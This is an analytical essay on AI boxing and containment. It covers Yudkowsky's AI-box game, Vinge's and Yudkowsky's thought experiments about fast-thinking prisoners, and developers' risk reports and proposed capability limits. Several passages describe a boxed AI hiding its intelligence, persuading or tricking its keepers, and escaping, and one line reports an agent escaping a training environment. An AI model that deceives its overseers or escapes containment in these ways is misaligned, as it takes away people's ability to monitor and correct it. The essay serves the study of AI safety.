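# Anchoring on human-level adversaries when judging AI containment

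## What AI boxing is and why people judge it safe

AI boxing means keeping an AI on isolated hardware and limiting its communication with people. Those who propose it usually add oversight, where someone monitors what the system writes and does, and steps in when something looks wrong. Boxing and oversight together make up containment. Many people reasonably suggest some form of containment when they first hear that advanced AI might be dangerous, since laboratories hold dangerous germs and prisons hold dangerous people in much the same way. A long-standing reply is that containment looks adequate to them only because they are picturing a clever human prisoner, when the system might be far more capable than any human.

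Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, opens his 2002 web page on the "AI-Box Experiment" with a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, until its builders are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than people do, would simply persuade its keepers to release it. Extra security on the hardware would not help, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot imagine anything such an AI could tell him that would change his mind, and says that whatever it comes up with, "I can always just say no." The second offers to settle the matter by playing the AI in a private chat channel, which is how the AI-box game began.

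The proposer has volunteered to be what writers call the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it. His plan was to hold the AI until people were convinced it was safe, which requires someone who is open to being convinced. A gatekeeper who always refuses cannot be persuaded, but he has also abandoned the plan, because he would never release even a safe AI.

Cutting the AI off completely does not solve the problem either, because a box is useless without a channel, which is any route by which information passes between the AI and the outside. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reports the philosopher David Chalmers's point that nobody could interact with a perfectly leakproof system or even observe it. With a channel open, the box can fail in two ways, which *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists as challenges that any such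 scheme has to meet. The AI may find a way to act on the world directly, or it may persuade someone to let it out. To guard against direct action, designers can deny it control of any machinery, wipe its memory at intervals, or run it inside a virtual world where hostile intentions would show first. To guard against persuasion, they can narrow the channel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an AI that only answers questions, and Yampolskiy describes an extreme version that replies only "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", on one topic. Such a system has little room to argue for its release or to explain how to cure a disease, so anyone who builds a box has to trade some usefulness for safety.

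### Where the proposal came from

The idea is older than the dialogue. Yampolskiy traces it to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) credits Drexler with the view that superhuman machines will arrive soon and that people can confine them, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" because he expected a fast enough mind to work out an escape.

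Drexler also designed a box in some detail, but for replicators, the microscopic self-copying machines that much of *Engines of Creation* is about. He wanted people to be able to experiment with them, so he described a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Around it were layers of sensors and a demolition charge that would destroy the contents if anything pierced the layers. The design let information out while keeping replicators in. He expected little trouble in containing simple replicators, because they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He thought it would be much harder to keep thieves from stealing them, which he called "a game played against intelligent opponents". In a note on machines able to hold a human conversation, he also warned that they could "plot and scheme", perhaps to get people to give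 them more information and ability. So Drexler already saw that how well a barrier works depends on the opponent.

Researchers mostly agreed with Vinge. By 2012 the general consensus, as far as Yampolskiy could tell, was that nobody could sustain such confinement. That is one reader's impression of a small literature, and it concerns confinement that has to last. A year earlier, in *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) had himself proposed a protocol for a more secure box, hoping it might delay the harm while people benefited from the machine's abilities. A box may still be worth having for the time it holds, even if it eventually fails, and much of the disagreement over boxing is about how long that time is and what people could do with it.

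### Why the plan reassures people

Most people have refused a salesman, and they expect refusing a machine to feel much the same. In the discussion around *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's account of losing one of the games, a commenter planned to play the gatekeeper by replying to every offer that it might well be so, but the AI was staying in. The commenter thought that the job, done properly, amounts to "being bored for two hours". The writer of another remark in that discussion would respond to a real AI by calling its case plausible, sleeping on it and asking some other smart people. That is closer to how a sensible institution would behave, and real oversight can allow it even though the game forbids it.

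People also judge boxing safe because somebody can switch the machine off if it misbehaves. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces a 1970 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good suggested how a machine could get around this. It could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and favour older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Such an AI would never have to win an argument with the person at the switch, because it would have chosen that person. However, Good's machine is already an adviser whose recommendations people follow, unlike a boxed AI with one gatekeeper and no say over staffing. His scenario is therefore a stronger argument against trusting an off switch in general than against a strict box.

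Some of the reassurance comes from a failure of imagination. One of the reactions to the games collected in *Shut up and do the impossible* is "I simply can't imagine anyone being that convincing." The proposer in the dialogue makes his case in the same terms. But a winning argument can exist even if they can't think of one, just as a grandmaster can beat a chess beginner who can't see how he would lose.

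### Three claims in one reply

The usual reply to the proposer depends on the difference between a human-level adversary and a superintelligence. A human-level adversary has roughly the speed, knowledge and cunning of a clever person. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is close to how Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. The capability gap is the difference between the contained system's abilities and those of the people containing it.

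The reply consists of three claims, which people often assert together. The diagnosis is the psychological claim that people trust containment because they picture a human-level adversary. The correction is advice about reasoning, that anyone who has done this should become less confident when they picture something more capable. The verdict is a claim about the world, that containment would fail against a superintelligence.

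Suppose a firm tests a new door lock by giving fifty passers-by bent paper clips. None of them opens it, and a householder who reads the result decides that the lock will keep burglars out. Somebody objects that a professional locksmith might try the door. The objection is sound, because the householder's confidence came entirely from amateurs' failures, and a locksmith can do whatever a passer-by can do and more. But no locksmith has tried the lock, and a weak test is not evidence of a weak lock, so the lock may still be excellent.

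Let h(c) be the probability that a particular box, run by particular people, holds against a system of capability c that is trying to get out. According to the diagnosis, people who try to estimate h(superintelligence) arrive at a figure close to h(human). The correction requires only that h(superintelligence) be lower than h(human), while the verdict requires it to be close to zero. Suppose h(human) is 0.95. If h(superintelligence) is 0.85, the diagnosis may well be true and the correction is right, but the verdict is false. If it is 0.02, the verdict is practically true. We can't determine which figure is closer to the truth from the psychology of the person making the estimate.

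More ability gives the prisoner more options, so h should not rise as c rises, but it may stay level where the barrier does not depend on the prisoner's skill. A bricked-up doorway, for example, stops both an amateur and a locksmith. Whether any part of a useful AI box works this way is an open question, but the proposer's "no" might. He makes no estimate of the AI's powers. He relies on his own will, and he believes that a refusal works equally well against a fool and a genius. If so, the diagnosis of anchoring does not apply to him, because his confidence never rested on a picture of a human prisoner. The doubter answers that the AI "would make you want to let it out", so that the gatekeeper's will fails along with his judgment. That is a claim about what superintelligent persuasion could do, and it needs its own support.

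One can argue that boxing is unsafe without claiming that people anchor on human-level adversaries. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from computability theory, the mathematics of what a computer program can and cannot work out. Its argument succeeds or fails on its premises, whatever kind of adversary people imagine.

### Anchoring and scope insensitivity

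Anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient reference point and adjust too little, is one explanation for how people could underestimate a superintelligence's ability to talk its way out of a box. They may begin with the most persuasive human they can think of, perhaps a con artist, and then imagine someone only somewhat quicker and better read. A human starting point is understandable because, as the editors' introduction to Drexler's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* observes, the AI of the day was so rudimentary that early discussion of advanced AI had to rely on ideas about human thinking.

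Scope insensitivity means reacting in much the same way to quantities that differ by orders of magnitude. Someone told that a boxed AI thinks ten times as fast as its gatekeeper, and then that it thinks a million times as fast, may register both as "very fast" and give the same estimate of the danger. Unlike anchoring, this error doesn't require a particular starting point. A new starting picture should shift an anchored judgment, but a person who is insensitive to scope would give the same answer for a small capability gap and a huge one, whatever picture came first.

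Both labels imply a standard of correctness, which is hard to establish here. To say that someone has moved "too little" from the human case, a critic needs an independent estimate of how far h falls between a human and a superintelligence. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a person who answers 0.9 is off by only 0.05. Critics who accuse the proposer of anchoring are therefore often assuming their conclusion about h, or something close to it, to show that he is biased.

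### The two positions

In the dialogue, the doubter accepts that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human but denies that it would hold a transhuman one. Neither speaker considers an AI roughly as capable as the people guarding it.

On one view, represented by Vinge and Yudkowsky, superintelligence is the case that matters. Intuitions about human prisoners and guards are then misleading, and people who corrected for them would lose most of their faith in boxes. Others think it is sound to plan against a roughly human-level adversary, at least for a period, because containment will have to hold systems of about that strength first. They can accept that people anchor on human-level adversaries and still deny that this is a mistake. In the notation above, the two sides may even agree about h and differ over which values of c to expect. Someone who gives a 0.8 chance to facing a human-level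 system and 0.2 to facing a superintelligence, with h at 0.95 and 0.02, should put the chance that the box holds at about 0.76. If the odds are reversed, that chance drops to about 0.21.

The two sides disagree about whether people who judge a box start by imagining a human prisoner, and whether the bias is as large as the diagnosis requires. They also disagree about whether the gap between humans and chimpanzees, or between adults and small children, can teach anyone about the gap between humans and machines. Another question is what the AI-box game can reveal about a non-human opponent, since both players are human. There may be limits that bind any AI, however clever, in which case a builder could judge a box without guessing what the AI inside would do. People have now tried to contain real AI systems, and some of those systems have got out, so part of the dispute can draw on evidence.

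## The case that people picture a clever human prisoner

Writers who think people picture a clever human prisoner mostly argue for this with thought experiments. They ask the reader to imagine the box from the AI's position instead of the guard's, expecting it to seem much weaker from the inside. Vinge gave a short example in 1993 and Yudkowsky a much longer one in 2008.

### A prisoner with more time

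In the original version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) writes, "Imagine yourself confined to your house". You have only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge has "little doubt" that within some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

Ten years is about 316 million seconds. Because you think a million times faster than the masters, you can do ten years of thinking in 316 seconds of their time, a little over five minutes. If they lock up for the night and are gone for twelve hours, you have nearly 1,400 years to prepare before they return.

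The prisoner in Vinge's example is no cleverer than the reader. Vinge starts with the human prisoner that people who propose a box already imagine and changes only how fast the prisoner thinks relative to the masters, so nobody can object that the prisoner's powers are unimaginable. The masters keep the prisoner because they want "helpful advice", and a plan that frees the prisoner could reach them as the advice they asked for.

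But speed gives the prisoner more time to think without giving him more information. If a master takes thirty seconds to read and answer a message, the prisoner waits almost a year for each reply and gets about ten replies in his ten years of thought. Vinge gives no argument that this would be enough to escape, which depends on how much the prisoner already knew about the masters and how careful they are.

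Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that thinks much faster than we do, and he expects that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. For a prisoner thinking a million times faster than its captors, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than extra speed. Vinge can't say precisely what it would be like, but he thinks the difference is profound. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

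Vinge adds that most speculation about superintelligence seems to rest on the weak model. (He softened "most" to "many" in the revised version of the paper.) If he is right, even people who take superintelligence seriously are picturing a human who thinks faster, and his own example of the house understates the problem. Readers can't take the exercise further, because they can imagine having more time but not being strongly superhuman.

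### A civilization in the box

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which the prisoner is the whole human race. It is set on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a regular sequence only when seen from Earth. Because each star can either brighten or dim, each change carries one bit of information.

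The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, so each row has 512 groups. The flickering stops after 256 rows. The message is therefore 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits long and has taken about seven weeks to arrive. On a computer it would fill half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph.

Scientists then spend ten years studying the grid. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, they show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories remain, either that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells step by step.

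When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits favour the five-dimensional hypothesis. A third, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate, and the humans have to make a major revision to their theory. The fourth adds little, and the next three look much as people expected. The humans are watching a film at one frame every ten years, and after seven frames they understand a good part of the physics of the world it shows.

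Thousands of years later, the film shows creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". By now the humans are fairly sure that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computer, and they think its owners are not very bright. They plan to talk their way out and to hide how clever they are until then. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. The humans then persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, and trick one alien into mixing vials that arrive by post. The vials produce microscopic machines, which finally let the humans act at a reasonable speed. This happens three alien days, or half a billion human years, after the aliens began speaking to them.

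### What the escape depends on

Half a billion years, or about 183 billion days, pass for Yudkowsky's humans in three alien days. The humans therefore think about 61 billion times faster than their keepers, which is some sixty thousand times the speed advantage held by the prisoner in Vinge's house. For the aliens, the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second, a plausible interval for a fast camera, and the million years of waiting last less than nine minutes.

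Yudkowsky gives the prisoners the advantage of numbers as well as speed. Most people spend the eons in frozen sleep while a crew of nine "supergeniuses" runs the planet. Over that time, a hundred million more people are born, serve on the crew and then go into frozen sleep themselves. Nine people on duty for half a billion years do 4.5 billion years of work, or about 45 years for each of the hundred million.

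The plan also needs nearly perfect cooperation for more than a thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. In all that time, nobody warns the aliens, bargains with them separately or accidentally reveals how clever humans are. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this difficulty, because his crew members are clones known to work well together, and computer safeguards supervise them. Many copies of one AI might cooperate that well, but the story gives no reason to think so except that its clones do.

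The aliens are very poor guards. They take about thirty of their minutes to grant Internet access, and none of them seems to check what the humans do with it. In this report's terms, they have a box without oversight, so a supporter of containment can fairly say that they never tried containment. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that slow, dim overseers would have missed the plot anyway. However, the humans could not connect themselves to the Internet, no matter how fast they thought. They had to persuade the aliens to do it, which according to the story was "not difficult in an absolute sense" because the aliens were not very bright.

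The story assumes that superintelligent persuasion would work, so it is weak evidence that containment would fail. It better supports the claim that people picture a clever human prisoner. A reader who thought a sealed computer was obviously safe, and who feels less sure after imagining half a billion years inside one, has learned that their first judgment depended on who they had pictured in there.

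### Large limits and small ones

Yudkowsky was answering people who had told him that a finite amount of data puts a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce. He agrees that this limit exists. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a question does not help answer it. But thirty well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a billion, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

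He measures the story's scientists against Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that no real machine could fully carry out. It considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on each new bit. By that standard, his civilization of Einsteins wastes nearly all the data it receives. He would bet that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its data efficiently, though he doesn't trust himself to set limits on one.

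He describes the mistake of hearing that something is bounded and concluding that "the bound must be a reasonable-looking quantity on the scale I'm used to". He points out that a supernova's power is bounded, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

It is easy to make the same mistake about a boxed AI. A text channel limits what the AI can learn about its gatekeeper, but the amount may be larger than "limited" suggests. A gatekeeper who types forty words a minute for two hours produces about 4,800 words. At roughly one bit of information per letter, that is well over 20,000 bits. Much of this information will have nothing to do with the gatekeeper's weaknesses, and the total doesn't measure how much an AI could do with the rest, but it is a large amount to dismiss without examining it.

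### The ghost in a box

In a follow-up essay, *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why he used a whole civilization to make a point about a single machine. He thought that if he had described a superintelligence in a box looking through a webcam, people would have asked how it could know how to interpret a flat picture, and "wouldn't apply even their own creativity" to the question. They would have pictured "a ghost in a box" labeled a superintelligence, and assumed it wouldn't know how to read a picture because nobody had told it.

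In the usual diagnosis, people picture a clever human prisoner, and so at least credit the prisoner with human resourcefulness. The ghost is less resourceful than the reader. It knows only what its makers told it and waits for the next instruction. If Yudkowsky is right about his readers, many of them start by picturing something below human level. A thought experiment then has to raise the prisoner to their own level before it can take them past Einstein on Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which starts with the mouse. His claim is an experienced lecturer's guess about his audience, and he offers no evidence of how common the ghost is.

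The essay also roughly estimates how much ability human minds leave unused. If an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them in a month, but nobody comes near that. Yudkowsky attributes this to evolution, which fitted people for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, so they do science with brains made for other work. The figure counts five-minute slots and ignores the years of failed attempts and experiments that usually come before an insight, so it doesn't show how many a better mind would have.

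### Arguments nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky's first opponent in the AI-box games said he found it hard to imagine "any possible combination of words" that would make him go against something he had firmly resolved in advance. The second said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get him to release it. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky replies that a person in this position is "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". An argument that would persuade them may still exist, even though they haven't thought of it.

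If you try to think of a message that would persuade you and fail, how much that failure should count depends on how likely you were to find such a message if one existed. Suppose you start with a 50 percent chance that one exists. If an evening's search had a 5 percent chance of finding it, then after finding nothing you should still put the probability that it exists at about 49 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding it, you should lower the probability to about 9 percent. A gatekeeper who has thought about it for five minutes, and who has no special gift for persuasion, is much closer to the first case.

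The guesses about how Yudkowsky won are some evidence that these searches for a winning argument are poor. People tend to suggest that he threatened to destroy the world or offered a trillion dollars, but he notes that a sensible gatekeeper would keep refusing.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. A con artist also knows approaches his victims have never considered, so the argument should lower people's trust in their own resistance even against a human. It can't show that a winning message exists, since the doubters haven't produced one either. It also doesn't weaken the part of the first opponent's confidence that rested on his resolve.

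### Later versions

The thought experiment has changed little since 2008, apart from its numbers. In a 2023 letter in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky told readers to picture an entire alien civilization, initially confined to computers and thinking at millions of times human speed, rather than a lifeless, bookish thinker sending hostile emails. On Lex Fridman's podcast the same year, he asked Fridman to imagine being the fast thinker in the box and repeatedly had to bring him back to the exercise. An animated adaptation of the alien story followed in 2024.

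Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since proposed a more modest picture, which they present as a minimum. They imagine a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has used a similar image in a much more hopeful essay about what AI could achieve, so people who doubt containment are no longer the only ones who use it.

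The choice of speed makes a great difference to what the prisoners could do:

| Speed ratio | Ten years of thought take | A one-minute wait feels like | Half a billion years take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (nation of scientists) | about 9 hours | about 7 days | 50,000 years |
| 1 million (prisoner in the house) | about 5 minutes | about 2 years | 500 years |
| 61 billion (alien story) | about 5 milliseconds | about 116,000 years | 3 days |

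At ten thousand to one, the escape in the alien story would take 50,000 years of the aliens' time if the humans needed as long as they do in the story. They might need less, since they spent much of that time waiting for the aliens. Still, the later picture has to depend more on what a nation of experts could do in days or weeks, and less on speed. That makes it easier to believe and gives the guards more time to notice something.

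Picturing aliens also brings in an assumption about motives. The humans in the story have no loyalty to the creatures outside, and the reader has no reason to want them to. Developers train today's systems on human writing, however, and one response to the Fridman interview was that such a system might be more like a fast human among slow humans. The diagnosis concerns only ability, so someone could accept all of it and still expect the prisoner to have less reason to leave.

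### The falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be "under direct consideration". A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in a long 2023 post on the forum LessWrong and concluded that the passage is wrong or at least misleading.

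titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. A good enough reasoner could work out that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions, and that they can accelerate. After that the returns shrink quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

The evidence in the frames points away from Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two apples fall side by side and do not visibly move together. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each about ten billion times as hard. In ten seconds the pull would move an apple roughly a billionth of a metre. (The post gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either distance.) To explain the fall by attraction between masses,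 the AI would have to suppose that a body off camera is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

General relativity would be even harder to deduce from the two sample images, an apple and some grass. Astronomers found support for it in a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and in starlight that bends by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the sun. Neither effect is visible in such pictures. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both images were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

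Defenders can fairly point to Yudkowsky's wording. He said the theory would be under consideration, and a mind that already knew the relevant mathematics might list it alongside Newton's because both fit what the camera shows. titotal acknowledges a reading of this kind but answers that inventing an equation is different from deducing it, and that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything. titotal seems to be right about that, because a hypothesis on a very long list doesn't help an AI that can't tell which entry is true.

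The post concludes that "intelligence is not magic", because deductions need observations that suit the question. This corrects the picture of a mind that works everything out from almost nothing, and it gives some support to people who would keep an AI's channel narrow. It matters less for the systems developers actually build because, as titotal says, no real AI would be nearly so short of data. If developers train a system on a large part of what people have written, they give it the observations most useful for persuading people before they confine it.

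### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if everyone who trusts a box has pictured a human prisoner, the box might still hold. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and Yudkowsky himself warned against it in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). His example is August Kekulé, the chemist who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky thinks it is reasonable to ask where an idea came from when such evidence is missing, but he says that in disputes like this one, "if technical arguments exist, they get priority."

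*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) explains that showing a belief came from an unreliable process may show that it is unjustified, but not that it is probably false. Someone who forms beliefs by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, has no justification for them, but about half of the yes-or-no answers will be right. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Picturing a human prisoner isn't anti-reliable, because it gives the right answer whenever the AI is about as capable as a human, or whenever the box is strong enough for the difference not to matter.

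On this diagnosis, people's errors are systematic rather than random, since anyone who judges a superintelligence by a human's chances of escape will tend to overestimate how well a box would contain it. That is enough to justify advising people to be less confident in containment, but a verdict on whether containment would work requires evidence about the boxes themselves.

The same complaint comes up in other arguments about AI. Stevens (2026) objects that labelling critics of AI "denialists" prejudices readers against them and "just dodges the real work" of answering what they say. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay attributes some intellectuals' hostility to AI partly to motivated reasoning, but concedes that this doesn't refute their arguments.

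Supporters of boxing could just as easily explain the doubters' views by what the doubters picture. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says he came across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a planet-sized computer, when he was twelve, and he admits that drawing conclusions from science fiction is a fallacy. Supporters could attribute his low opinion of boxes to what he read as a boy, but that would not show whether a box would hold. Likewise, a critic who has correctly described what a proposer was picturing must still answer any specific argument the proposer has, such as that his channel is too narrow to carry anything dangerous.

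## The case for planning against a roughly human-level AI

Some supporters of containment picture a human-level adversary because they expect to face one, and the diagnosis of anchoring doesn't refute their argument. Similarly, engineers who build a bridge pier in a river first put up a cofferdam, a temporary wall that keeps the water out while they work. They design it for the floods they expect over the next year or two. They know larger floods are possible, but the wall only has to last until they finish the pier.

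### Near-human systems come first

Developers build AI as a series of models, each usually somewhat more capable than the last. Unless one model jumps far ahead, they will have to contain roughly human-level systems before superintelligent ones. Containment that holds these earlier systems gives developers time to test them. They can give a model tasks in a sealed environment, see whether it lies or tries to find a way out, and retrain or delete it if it does. They can also have it do useful work under supervision, perhaps on how to check its successors. If they lose control of a near-human system, they may never get to use their plans for containing a superintelligence.

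James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy took a similar view in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They treated containment as a temporary tool that should be stricter for more capable systems.

Suppose a box has a 2 percent chance of failing in each of its first three months, and this monthly chance doubles every three months because developers keep putting more capable models inside. The box then has an 83 percent chance of lasting six months but only a 38 percent chance of lasting a year. Whether it is worth building depends on what people could do in those first six months.

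Developers already use containment in this temporary way, though more loosely than in the old proposals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sealed environments for training and testing, automated monitoring of the models' behavior inside the company, and reviews of proposed code changes. The models are hardly boxed, since they do real work on company systems.

The argument depends on capability rising gradually. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, containment designed for a near-human system might have to hold a much stronger one from the start.

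### A judgment that can expire

A safety judgment about AI can have a limit, like the load rating of a lift. An inspector who certifies a lift for 600 kilograms makes no claim about 900. Similarly, the people responsible for an AI safety judgment can claim that h(c), the chance that the box holds, is high for every capability up to a stated level, and withdraw the claim when a system passes that level. They don't extrapolate from a human to a superintelligence, so they make no estimate for superintelligence that anchoring could bias.

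Anthropic has published judgments like this since 2025. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They found it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use as of that summer. METR, an organization that tests AI systems and reviews developers' safety claims, noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended the judgment to future models only "within a specified scope of applicability".

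In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from AI that automates AI research. It limited its claim of low risk to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked AI that substantially speeds up research without fully automating it. A developer can therefore state a limit clearly and still put it in the wrong place. If the limit is full automation, a model could double the pace of research and the judgment of low risk would still formally apply.

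These judgments change. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists from ai.rud.is.

In its August argument, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. If a model did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Most of its confidence therefore comes from its beliefs about the models' abilities and aims rather than from its safeguards.

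METR's reviewers put even more weight on the models' abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

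Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Both sides can use this finding. It supports the claim that there has been a period in which people could work with capable AI at low risk, even with imperfect containment. But the failure of weak models to cause a catastrophe is little evidence that the monitoring would stop a stronger one. The judgment that the risk is low also has to lapse as the models improve, because it rested mainly on their limited ability.

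### Keeping the gap small

Developers could also try to keep the human-level assumption true by agreeing to limit how capable their systems become. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

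Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. They therefore propose limiting the capability gap between AI and people, instead of trusting a barrier to hold however large the gap becomes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do. They don't give a number for the threshold, or say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, which shows that a company can stop for a while.

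To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He says the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its education, it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. To measure its perplexity, a developer gives it text that it has not seen before and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss and the perplexity are

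loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity, on a set of its internal source code.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76, and it would be 50 percent at 0.69. These are small differences for such large changes in what the models can do.

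Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. If he is right, nobody can work out in advance which score would keep an AI near human level. The scale also has no obvious point that corresponds to human ability. A person guessing the next fragment of OpenAI's code would probably do worse than quite weak models, so perplexity doesn't directly measure the gap that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

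Pachocki wants the limits to hold until developers understand their models' behavior better and have better tools to monitor it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives one example of such a tool, a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This fits the case for planning against near-human AI, since people would use the time to improve their oversight before they faced anything stronger.

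### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit.

His most important objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. He compares OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

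| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a rule based only on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced model.

Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. They already measure it on different code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Finally, he worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

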